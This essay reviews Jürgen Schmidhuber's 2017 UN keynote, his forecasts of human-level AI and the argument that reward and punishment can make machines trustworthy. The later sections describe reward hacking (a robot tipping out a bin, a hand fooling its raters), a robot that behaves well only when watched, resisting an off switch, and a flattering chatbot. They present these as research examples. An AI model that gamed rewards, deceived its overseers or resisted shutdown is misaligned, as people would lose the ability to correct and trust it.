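# Jürgen Schmidhuber's keynote at the 2017 AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva

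## The summit and what Schmidhuber said

On 7 June 2017 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave one of the two opening keynotes at the first AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations meeting in Geneva. In about fifteen minutes he predicted that artificial intelligence would match human intelligence within a few decades and then exceed it. He compared training robots to raising children, and described an AI civilisation that would spread from Earth across the galaxy. Other researchers dispute how soon such AI will come, whether reward and punishment can make it trustworthy, and what would happen to people once it had surpassed them.

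### The summit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technology, ran the summit from 7 to 9 June with the XPRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit that awards prizes for solutions to large practical problems. Twenty UN agencies joined as partners. The theme was the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's seventeen aims in areas such as poverty, hunger, health and the environment. According to the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), there were 500 participants in Geneva and 5,000 webcast connections.

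The summit has since grown a good deal. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that the seventh edition, in July 2026, had 50 UN partner agencies and hosted the first meeting of a new commission of heads of state and company chiefs. Together with a UN forum on digital development in the same week, it drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

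The ITU's programme, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), allotted 45 minutes on the first morning to keynotes under the heading "Moonshots". Marcus Shingles, the head of XPRIZE, moderated and told the audience that the word meant aiming for a tenfold improvement when others would settle for 10%. Rupert Stadler, the chief executive of Audi, spoke first, mostly about self-driving cars and the ethics of handing decisions to machines. Schmidhuber spoke next.

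### The speaker and his networks

Schmidhuber was scientific director of IDSIA, an AI research institute in southern Switzerland, and president of NNAISENSE, a company he had founded with four colleagues to build general-purpose AI. He had been interested in machines that improve themselves since he was a student in Munich. According to Synced's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2017), an account of a talk he gave in Beijing ten days before the summit, his 1987 thesis described programs that could revise their own learning algorithms. But in 2017 he was known mainly for a more practical invention, long short-term memory (LSTM), which he and Sepp Hochreiter had introduced in a 1997 paper.

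LSTM is a kind of neural network, a program of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Schmidhuber explained neural networks to the Geneva audience by comparing them to the brain. He said the human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, each connected to some 10,000 others. Some take in sights and sounds, some control the muscles, and the ones in between do the thinking. An artificial network copies this arrangement in a much simpler form. He called it "totally stupid" at the start, because its connection strengths are random. Training then changes them until the network can do something useful, such as driving a car.

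LSTM gives a neural network a memory for earlier inputs, which the network uses to interpret later ones. This helps with speech recognition because sound reaches a phone as a stream of signals, a new one every few milliseconds, and no single signal identifies a word. After training on recordings of many speakers, an LSTM network can turn the whole stream into text.

### The talk in order

The ITU's live captions of the whole opening session, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), are the fullest account of the talk. Schmidhuber began with a joke about three condemned prisoners. The German's last wish is to give a speech, and the Briton's is to be shot before the German starts.

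He then said that as a boy he had wanted to have as large an impact as possible, and had concluded that he must build something that would learn to become much smarter than he was. It could then solve the problems he could not, and he could retire. He told the audience that this was still his plan, and that the only difference was that more people were listening.

Schmidhuber said that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all made heavy use of methods his labs had developed, and that one of them, LSTM, did the speech recognition on the smartphones of everyone in the room. Google's speech recognition improved by almost 50% when it switched to LSTM in 2015, he said (the captions don't include the measure used). Google Translate switched in November 2016. He added that the female voice of Amazon's Echo speaker came from an LSTM network that had learned to talk, rather than from a recording. According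 to his university's biography, USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, these methods were used on more than 2 billion Android phones and for over 4 billion translations a day at Facebook.

He then turned to medical imaging, where his team had won a cancer-detection contest about five years earlier. He had used a similar example in Beijing, which Synced describes as a slice of breast tissue in which a network learns to pick out dangerous cells. He told the Geneva audience that health care makes up 10% of the world's GDP and that methods like these would transform all of it and let many people live longer, healthier lives. "This is AI for Good," he said. This was about the only part of the talk that dealt with the summit's theme.

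He used the board game Go as a contrast. DeepMind, a company strongly influenced by one of his former students, had recently built the world's best Go player. But a Go board shows the whole position, so a network without memory can map what it sees directly to a good move. A robot in the real world needs memory because, even with a hundred million inputs, it can't sense what is behind it.

Schmidhuber then turned to the future. The machines that mattered most to him were ones that set their own goals, and he showed a small robot that learns somewhat as a baby does. One part of the system builds a model that predicts what will happen, for instance how a dropped apple speeds up as it falls. Whenever the model learns something new, the system generates an internal reward. That reward trains a second part, which chooses the robot's actions, to carry out experiments that teach the model something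 new. Schmidhuber called the result an "artificial physicist" and insisted that it was not science fiction, because it was already running.

Self-improving AI, which changes its own learning method so that it learns better, came next. He expected this in the near future, along with AI on the level of a small monkey. He thought the step from there to human-level AI, which matches people across nearly all mental tasks, would be short, because evolution took about 3.5 billion years to produce a monkey but only a few tens of millions more to produce human intelligence. He also expected computing power to keep getting ten times cheaper every five years.

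Schmidhuber proposed education as the way to keep AI beneficial. Parents can't prove that their children will always behave reasonably, but they educate them anyway. He said that his group did the same with its robots, rewarding them for doing right and punishing them for doing wrong.

In the long run, however, he said the machines would "transcend us". They would see that most resources are in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, and they would set their own goals and expand where people could not follow. He briefly discussed NNAISENSE and a project with Audi in which a model car had learned to park without a teacher. He then said the machines' expansion would begin this century, for which he told the audience he was sorry, and would cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

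He closed by calling all this much more than another industrial revolution. He said that a new type of life was emerging, that the universe "wants to become intelligent", and that it was a privilege to see the beginnings and contribute to them.

### How good the record is

The ITU captions were typed live and carry a warning that they are a rough draft and may not be verbatim. Go appears as "goal", convolutional networks (a type used for images) as "conclusional" ones, and NNAISENSE as "Nasons". The captioners also marked three places in Schmidhuber's talk where the sound cut out, all before the medical example.

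The captions also omit some of his words without marking the gaps, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to quote him. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), an extract that the ITU prepared and the trade site reposted the day after the talk, contains lines missing from the captions. In one, he says flatly that humans will not stay "the crown of creation". In another, he compares the coming change to the invention of life itself. His forecast also differs between the two versions. In the captions, he has no doubt that AI comparable to humans will arrive within the next few decades, with superhuman AI "after that". In the extract, he is less certain of the date, adding that "no one can say exactly when", but he expects superhuman AI to follow "very soon".

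The extract covers only the later part of the talk, and someone has tidied it. For example, it has an ellipsis where, in the captions, Schmidhuber apologises for the start of the expansion. The captions are the better guide to the order of the talk, but the extract is better for the wording of the passages it covers. The webcast is the final authority, and the talk runs from 1:02:00 to 1:17:20 in it.

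The Geneva programme lists no title for Schmidhuber's keynote, and the webcast archive of the ITU (2017) files the recording under the name of the session. "True Artificial Intelligence Will Change Everything" would fit the talk well, and he used that title often. He used it in Beijing in May 2017, according to Synced, and at a London event that Meetup's *Juergen Schmidhuber* announced at short notice. He also used it for a seminar in Nanjing, and in the abstract, *True artificial Intelligence will Change Everything* (2017), he promises that AIs will "colonise the universe". His TEDx talk near Lake Como in November 2017, *True Artificial Intelligence will change everything*, opens with the same boyhood plan. He may have shown the title on a slide in Geneva, which captions would not capture. Without that evidence, it is safer to leave the keynote untitled and treat the title as the name of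 a talk he was giving in several versions at the time.

In the captions, Schmidhuber never addresses the fear that AI will destroy humanity. After the passage on education, he describes the future without alarm. The only catastrophe he mentions is one that would prevent superhuman AI, which he says is sure to come unless people "mess it up through a nuclear war or something". The captions have unmarked gaps, so a sentence of rebuttal could be missing, but a longer argument is unlikely to be missing from both the captions and the extract.

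### Reception

The ITU chose the most spectacular part of the talk to promote. Its extract ran under the headline "The AI civilization will expand into space". It gave the methods that companies such as Google and Apple were already using a line of biography, and left out the cancer detection altogether. Inside the hall the same passage may have gone down less well. Jeremy Wilks of the broadcaster Euronews wrote that Schmidhuber "slightly loses his audience" when he gets to the galaxy. (The report, Wilks's *UN Summit on AI* (2017), puts the conquest of the galaxy at 10,000 years. Both the captions and the ITU's extract have a few hundred thousand.)

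Most journalists covered other parts of the summit. The ITU's list of press coverage, *In the News* (2017), includes more than a dozen headlines about Sophia, a humanoid robot on show there, and several about Audi. None of them names Schmidhuber. The ITU's later report on the summit cites him for Google Translate and the Echo voice, but mistakenly credits Google Translate with the 50% gain he had claimed for speech recognition. It also notes, without naming anyone, that some participants did not think humans would necessarily have a role in the future.

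Intellectual Property Watch's *Summit*, a news report from the first day, contrasted Schmidhuber with several UN officials who wanted caution. It described his prospect of robots outsmarting people as "artificial intelligence bliss". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that no technical barrier prevented machines from deciding to kill without human involvement. Frank La Rue of UNESCO asked that technology remain at the service of people. Among the officials, Margaret Chan, then head of the World Health Organization (WHO), got the most space.

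Chan had visited many countries where most health facilities lacked electricity and running water, and according to the ITU captions, she said she would be hard pressed to promote AI there. She doubted that a machine could ever imitate genuine compassion. She asked whether a patient could sue a machine for malpractice, and pointed out that many poor countries have little health data for an AI system to learn from. She also asked what good an early diagnosis of breast cancer is in a country that cannot treat it, a question that applies directly to Schmidhuber's best example.

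Chan and Schmidhuber disagreed less than this contrast suggests. She called the potential of AI in health care "huge" and thought it could speed up the reading of scans and reduce the workload of overworked staff, which is close to what Schmidhuber had said about medicine. She was also not answering him. She spoke after the coffee break and may not have heard his talk, since the ITU's head had said during the welcome that a guest, evidently Chan (the captions have "Madam Chung"), would arrive late. Her objection was about who would benefit from the AI of 2017, and she did not address his forecasts for the coming decades. Two AI researchers on the same day's programme, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, did discuss the longer term, and both thought human-level AI was much further off than Schmidhuber did.

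## How soon human-level AI would come, and by what route

Schmidhuber gave his forecast in pieces scattered through the talk. Put together, they make an argument in four steps:

1. Computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, and will go on doing so.
2. A small device costing about 1,000 euros will therefore compute as much as a human brain before long.
3. Self-improving software will follow close behind the hardware.
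4. AI will first reach the level of a small monkey, and the last step to human level will be short, as it was in evolution.

Readers can check the hardware claims fairly directly against chip prices since 2017. For the software, Schmidhuber relied on thirty years of his own research, most of which he had no time to explain in Geneva.

### Machines that improve their own learning

Engineers normally write a learning algorithm once, and it stays the same however much the system learns. Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis added a second level of programs that revised the learning programs below them, with further levels above. In his Lake Como talk, he said this could go on with no limits except those of logic and physics.

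A system free to rewrite itself can make itself worse. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed a design that avoids this, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with a program for its ordinary work and a set of axioms describing its own hardware and code, its environment and its rewards. While doing its ordinary work, it also searches for proofs. It changes its code only when it finds a proof that making the change now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and searching further, which might turn up a better change. The machine can rewrite any part of itself in this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

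Nobody has built a Gödel machine that does anything useful. It needs axioms that correctly describe the world, and proofs about the effects of rewriting a large program are very hard to find. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some true statements have no proof, possibly including the ones the machine needs.

Dropping the proofs has worked better. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, describes a coding agent that edits its own code, tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of working versions to build on. Its score on a benchmark of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. But the agent changed only its tools and working methods, not the underlying language model.

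Artificial curiosity supplies the experience for a self-improving machine to learn from. The robot in Schmidhuber's talk earned a reward for learning something new, and the exact rule matters here. His first version, from 1990, rewarded the system when its predictions were wrong. A system like that might sit forever in front of television static, which it can never predict. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement:

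reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

Both errors come from the same observations. Static now earns no reward, because the model never gets better at predicting it. A blank wall earns none either, because the model already predicts it perfectly. The system gets the most reward by looking for things it can't predict yet but can learn to predict.

### The price of computing

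Tenfold growth in five years is 58% a year, or a doubling every 1.5 years. At that rate, the increase is 100,000-fold over 25 years, the figure Schmidhuber used in Geneva, and about 80-fold from June 2017 to December 2026.

The actual trend has been somewhat slower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, which means performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range of 36% to 66% a year includes Schmidhuber's rate. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over.

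A longer comparison gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, while Schmidhuber's rule predicts an increase of about 63 times over nine years. An older Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processors released from 2006 to 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled only about every 2.5 years.

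| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over 9.5 years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's rule | 58% | 1.5 years | about 80-fold |
| AI chips since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.7 years | about 44-fold |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | about 32% | 2.5 years | about 14-fold |

People often confuse these hardware prices with the price of getting a given result from AI, which has fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year and attributes it to a combination of market forces, better hardware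 and better algorithms. Both figures fit better with Schmidhuber's expectation that software would also improve quickly than with his rule about hardware, which neither confirms.

Cheaper chips have also mattered less than he expected. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. So most of the growth in computing power came from companies spending more.

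### A brain for 1,000 euros

Nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of thousands, so it is unclear how close a cheap device is to matching it. Schmidhuber's figures for the cortex, 10 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, come to 10^14 connections. Each connection passes on perhaps one to a hundred signals a second.

Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), reviewed estimates of this kind and found that many lie between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that it was unlikely to take more than 10^21. Copying a particular brain in detail would take more. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), gave figures from 10^18 for a simple model of the neurons to 10^25 and beyond if the chemistry matters.

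By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 worth of AI chips could do about 10^14 operations a second at the end of 2025, assuming 16-bit numbers and peak speed and excluding the cost of the rest of the computer. That is already above Carlsmith's low figure of 10^13. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, $1,000 will buy 10^15 operations a second around 2032 and 10^17 in the early 2040s. Schmidhuber's "few decades" looks reasonable on this count. Marcus Shingles made a bolder prediction that morning, saying, according to the ITU captions, that a computer chip would equal a human brain by 2023 to 2025. Nvidia's H100 reaches 10^15 operations a second, but it cost about $30,000 in 2023.

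The lack of a cheap device turned out not to be the obstacle to human-level AI, though. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, or about 1.5 × 10^21 operations a second. If that isn't enough, the missing part is very probably software.

### From monkey to human

The evolutionary step is the weakest part of the argument. At Lake Como, Schmidhuber based it on the claim that technology evolves about a million times faster than biology, which would shrink the tens of millions of years between monkeys and humans to a few decades. But that factor can't be right for both this period and the 3.5 billion years before the monkey. It would turn the earlier period into 3,500 years of engineering, and he expected to cover that stretch within about a century of the first computers.

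Evolutionary history gives the argument some support. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent. So reasoning may need little extra machinery. But Moravec concluded that seeing and moving are hard for machines and reasoning is comparatively easy. If so, a machine need not pass through a monkey stage.

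Our own evolutionary history may also make intelligence look easier to evolve than it is. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom noted in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that any species able to ask how intelligence evolved must come from a planet where it did, however unlikely that was.

Schmidhuber had also worked out a date from history. Synced reports that in Beijing he said the gaps between great events shrink to a quarter of their length each time, which would put the next one in about 2030. That date depends heavily on which events count as great. In a 2006 paper, Schmidhuber had asked whether the pattern was only a by-product of how people remember the past.

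### Bengio and Marcus reply

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, spoke after the coffee break. He mentioned the excitement of the first session and said the field was really "very, very far from human level AI". According to the ITU captions, he said that systems would perhaps get twice as good every year, but that a lot of research remained.

His main reason was that nearly all the successful applications relied on supervised learning, in which people give the system the right answer for millions of examples. This limits AI to problems with large labelled datasets and leaves systems open to absurd mistakes. He showed two pictures of a dog that differed only by very slight changes to the pixels. The network called the altered one an ostrich.

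Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, closed the afternoon session. According to the captions in the ITU's *Transformations on the Horizon* (2017), he argued that intelligence has many parts, such as perception, common sense, language and reasoning, and that the field had made real progress only on perception. His rule of thumb was that AI might succeed at a task if a person could do it with less than a second of thought and engineers could collect an enormous amount of labelled data for it. AI could not learn from labelled data, he argued, to avoid sawing off the branch it was sitting on.

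Marcus said that scores in narrow fields such as chess had grown exponentially, but that there was no such data for general AI, where he saw no progress since Eliza, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. Some researchers hoped that a network could learn most of what it needed by watching unlabelled video. Marcus wished them luck but doubted that it would work. He thought machines needed more built-in structure, like that of a newborn ibex, which can't learn by trial and error not to fall off a mountain. He also wanted an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre just outside Geneva, because he did not believe AI would come out of a single lab.

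### The transformer

On 12 June 2017, five days after the talk, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need*. It introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models.

An LSTM network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in its memory. Each step depends on the one before, which makes training slow, and the network tends to lose details from much earlier in the text. A transformer processes all the words at once. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. In an operation called attention, the better one word's query matches another word's key, the more of that word's value it takes in. Training is much faster because chips can do these calculations in parallel. The largest model in the paper learned to translate English into German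 in three and a half days on eight P100 chips, and beat every earlier system on the standard test.

LSTM was at its peak at the time. At Lake Como, Schmidhuber said it accounted for almost 30% of the computing power Google's data centres used to run neural networks. Within a few years, transformers had replaced it in translation and most other language systems. It is still used in some smaller applications, and Sepp Hochreiter's group published an enlarged version, xLSTM, in 2024.

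Schmidhuber says he published a kind of transformer in 1991. In that work, one network learns to set another's connection strengths by combining pairs of patterns that act much like keys and values. He and his colleagues Imanol Schlag and Kazuki Irie showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) that this is mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of attention.

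Researchers who work on the simplified form accept the equivalence and build on it. The larger claim to priority has much less support. The 2017 design weights words differently and adds several other parts, and the paper that introduced it does not cite the 1991 work. Most accounts trace attention to a 2014 paper on translation by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio. In Geneva, Bengio had listed attention among the advances that were still mostly in the lab.

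### Who was right

Bengio was right that the need for labelled data was the real bottleneck in 2017. He told the summit that his lab was working hard on learning without labels, but he did not foresee how soon the bottleneck would be overcome. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it.

Marcus's rule of thumb has held up less well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems spend weeks working alone to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56% by July 2026. Progress in language and reasoning has come mainly from larger networks and more training, with little of the built-in structure that he thought necessary. He was more accurate about household robots, which he said were nowhere near ready.

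Schmidhuber expected AI to match a monkey's abilities before a mathematician's, and he got the order wrong. No robot yet has the all-round physical competence of a monkey. But OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model had also helped to solve long-open mathematics problems.

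His emphasis on learning from reward has held up better. Since September 2024, companies have released "reasoning" models trained to work through a problem before answering. They train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted results and penalizes unwanted ones. On Epoch AI's combined capabilities index, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without this training.

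### Bengio changes his mind

In Geneva, Bengio told the moderator that slowing research would not help and that regulation should apply at the point where people use the products. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That summer he wrote that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it was perhaps five to twenty years off.

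His estimate was now close to Schmidhuber's, but the shorter timescale alarmed him. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Schmidhuber had praised self-directed machines, which are nearly the opposite.

### What would settle the dispute

Some people think human-level AI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) was here. His colleague Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted. The model did score extremely well on tests. Besides the FrontierMath result, OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments.

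Scores like these can't settle the matter by themselves, because a job is more than a set of well-defined tasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even tests built from realistic office work have tasks so self-contained that a high score would not show that AI could do a whole profession. Epoch AI has tried something closer to a real job by giving six models, including OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, tasks from its own work. None of them met its standard for an employee, according to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If models began to pass tests like this in many professions, it would be hard to deny that human-level AI had arrived.

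Learning on the job is a separate test, and closer to what Schmidhuber had in mind. In July 2026 Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly and saw little evidence that they learned from experience. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 two months later suggests rapid progress at adapting to new environments, but that is different from improving over months of work. For physical skill, the natural test is comparison with Schmidhuber's own example, a crow, which can learn to use tools.

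The remaining route is self-improvement, and AI already helps to build its successors. It now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. People still choose most of the goals and decide what to release, and it is unclear how much faster progress would be without them. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that even millions of automated researchers might not bring runaway progress, because there are limits to how far anyone can divide up research and combine the results. Laboratories could measure this by doubling the number of automated researchers on a project and seeing how much sooner it finishes.

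## Whether reward and punishment make machines trustworthy

Schmidhuber's argument for the safety of AI takes up only a few sentences of the talk. After saying that AI would transform every profession, he asked what people could do to make sure it stayed "AI for Good". He answered by comparing training robots to raising children. He argued that nobody can prove that children or robots will always behave well, but trainers can educate robots with rewards and punishments. Intellectual Property Watch quoted him as saying "that's how they become valuable members of society".

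Rupert Stadler had considered written rules a few minutes earlier. According to the ITU captions, he brought up the three laws of robotics from science fiction, then pointed out that a self-learning system won't always have a human command to follow. Education at least suits self-learning machines.

### What the argument assumes

Schmidhuber assumes that proof is too much to ask, that training leaves a machine with lasting habits, and that the trainer can tell a right act from a wrong one.

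Most people would grant his point about proof, since nobody can prove much about how a network with billions of connections will respond to every possible input, and people trust doctors and pilots without proof. It is still surprising from the inventor of the Gödel machine. But that machine proves only that a change to its code will bring more reward, which doesn't protect people if the reward is a bad measure of what they want.

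The assumption about habits is riskier because reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded act, and different habits can lead to the same act. If someone always checks, a robot that is always honest earns the same rewards as one that is honest only when someone might check, so the trainer can't tell which one they have until the checking stops.

People can tell fairly easily whether a small robot in a laboratory has done something right or wrong, but this is much harder with an AI system that produces ten thousand lines of code.

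Schmidhuber's remarks on education are also in tension with other parts of the talk. A few minutes earlier, he had praised systems that "don't just slavishly do what people tell them to do", and shortly afterwards he said that the AI civilisation would set its own goals. These ideas may be compatible, since a good upbringing influences the goals that grown children choose, but Schmidhuber didn't make that argument. He went on to say, after a "however", that the machines would transcend us in the long run. He seems to have meant education to keep AI good for a while, and he offered no safeguard for the time after that.

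### Why he thinks the fear is overdone

In a May 2023 interview, six years after Geneva, Schmidhuber argued that the rise of AI was inevitable and that people should learn to embrace it, according to *Optimistic Rise Of Artificial Intelligence Is Not To Be Feared* (Taylor, 2023). He accepted that bad actors could misuse AI tools, but said that others could use the same tools against them.

An undated article from Teslarati quotes him as saying that about 95% of AI research is about making people's lives longer, healthier and happier. That may well be right, but it doesn't address critics' worries about accidents. Some chemical plants have exploded even though nearly all of them exist to make something useful.

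He has also discussed commercial pressure for friendly AI in a podcast interview, which VoiceRank lists without a date. The idea is that people won't buy AI that is bad for them, so companies have to make it friendly. This argument has some merit, but customers can only judge what they notice. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

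Schmidhuber is more persuasive about which risks are most pressing. According to an undated getAbstract summary, he accepts that AI poses some existential risk but considers older technologies such as the hydrogen bomb a greater threat today. Someone who agrees with that could still worry about the superhuman machines he predicts.

Some prominent researchers share Schmidhuber's impatience with the subject. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer, called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an October interview with Cerf (2026), and said such talk did real harm when it dominated public debate. But Jordan thinks the whole discussion is far-fetched, and Schmidhuber can't use that argument because he expects superhuman AI himself.

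### How machines differ from children

Children already want affection, feel shame and respond to other people's distress, and parents build on all of this when they educate them. The robots Schmidhuber described in 2017 started with random connections. Today's language models fit his analogy somewhat better, because they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing full of moral judgments. It is an open question whether they pick up human drives that way or only the ability to describe them.

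Children also stay weaker than adults for fifteen years or more, which gives parents time to notice and correct bad habits. After that, the police and the courts can still step in. People may have much less time to correct machines. At the rate Schmidhuber gave in his talk, the same money would buy a thousand times as much computing power after fifteen years.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, now prefers nearly the opposite comparison. In October 2026 he said that people are creating "alien beings", according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). A month earlier, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that AI systems care mainly about achieving the goal they are given, and not about human well-being. At a conference in August 2025, Hinton reversed the family analogy. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent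 being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so people should try to build AI with something like maternal instincts, though he did not know how.

Schmidhuber's other reassurances fit badly with his analogy. In the Teslarati article, he says people should worry about beings that resemble them and share their goals, because the result could be cooperation or war. The more an AI system resembles a child, the stronger the case for educating it, but also the more reason people have, by his reasoning, to worry about it.

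### The robot and the litter bin

Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for every piece of litter it puts in a bin, and the room has ten pieces. The trainer expects it to earn ten points and stop. But the robot can earn ten more by tipping out the bin and starting again, as often as it likes. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way its designers did not intend. (Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a similar example, with a vacuum cleaner, in their standard textbook on AI.)

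Punishment can remedy this only if the average penalty is larger than the reward. Suppose the trainer takes away 20 points for every tipping they see, and they see a quarter of them. Each extra round then earns the robot 10 points and loses it 5 on average, so it does best to keep going. To stop it, the trainer would have to see more than half of the tippings or make the penalty larger than 40 points.

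But if the robot can tell when the trainer is in the room, no penalty is large enough to stop it from tipping out the bin, because the punishment will teach it to do so only when it is alone.

The trainer could fix this particular case by rewarding the robot for a clean floor at the end of the day, regardless of how much litter went into the bin. But if the trainer judges the floor by looking at it, the robot can get the same reward by sweeping the litter under the rug.

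### Russell and the off switch

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was on the ITU programme for the last session on the day of Schmidhuber's talk. In the closing session two days later, he said he had spent much of his talk on risks because he was sure everyone else would cover the benefits, according to captions published by the ITU (2017). According to the ITU's summit report (2017), he compared people who give goals to machines with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell said that machines would be extremely good at carrying out instructions, and that people have a long history of specifying the wrong purpose.

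A common reply is that people can always turn the machine off. De Geyter (2017) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that Russell called this "ridiculous", but didn't include Russell's reasons. Russell (2017) had explained them in slides for a January conference, where he answered the same reply with "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that". He added that leaving out a survival instinct would not help, because it is "hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

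Russell's alternative changes the machine's aim. In a TED talk that spring, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) proposed that a robot's only aim should be to realise what people value, that it should start out uncertain what that is, and that it should learn about it from what people do. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) had outlined a mathematical version in January, a two-player game in which the human knows the values and the robot tries to maximise them without knowing them. In the best solutions, the robot has an incentive to ask questions before acting.

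Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out what this means for the off switch in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot is considering a plan and thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. It has three options:

- If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
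- If it explains the plan and leaves the switch to the owner, a sensible owner allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the robot gains by leaving the switch alone. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain about the plan, and it shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. With these numbers, the robot does better to go ahead without asking if it thinks the owner would choose wrongly more than 40% of the time. That is a serious weakness, because a superhuman machine might have good reason to think its owner errs that often. Ryan Carey added in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a robot with a mistaken model of human values can also lose its reason to obey.

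Russell and Schmidhuber both want people to teach machines, but they differ on the role of the reward. Schmidhuber's robot has the reward as its goal, while Russell's treats it as evidence of what the trainer wants. A robot that took its points as a sign that people like clean floors would have no reason to tip out the bin. But nobody has shown how to make a large language model treat its rewards that way. Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit is trying to build AI with no goals of its own, told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year.

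### Training by human feedback

On 12 June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind posted *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the robot's reward. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

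OpenAI also described a failure in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera. The people comparing the clips rewarded this because the hand appeared to be grasping the object.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked answers written by the model. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a smaller trained model with less than a hundredth as many connections as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, the rate of made-up facts fell from 41% to 21%.

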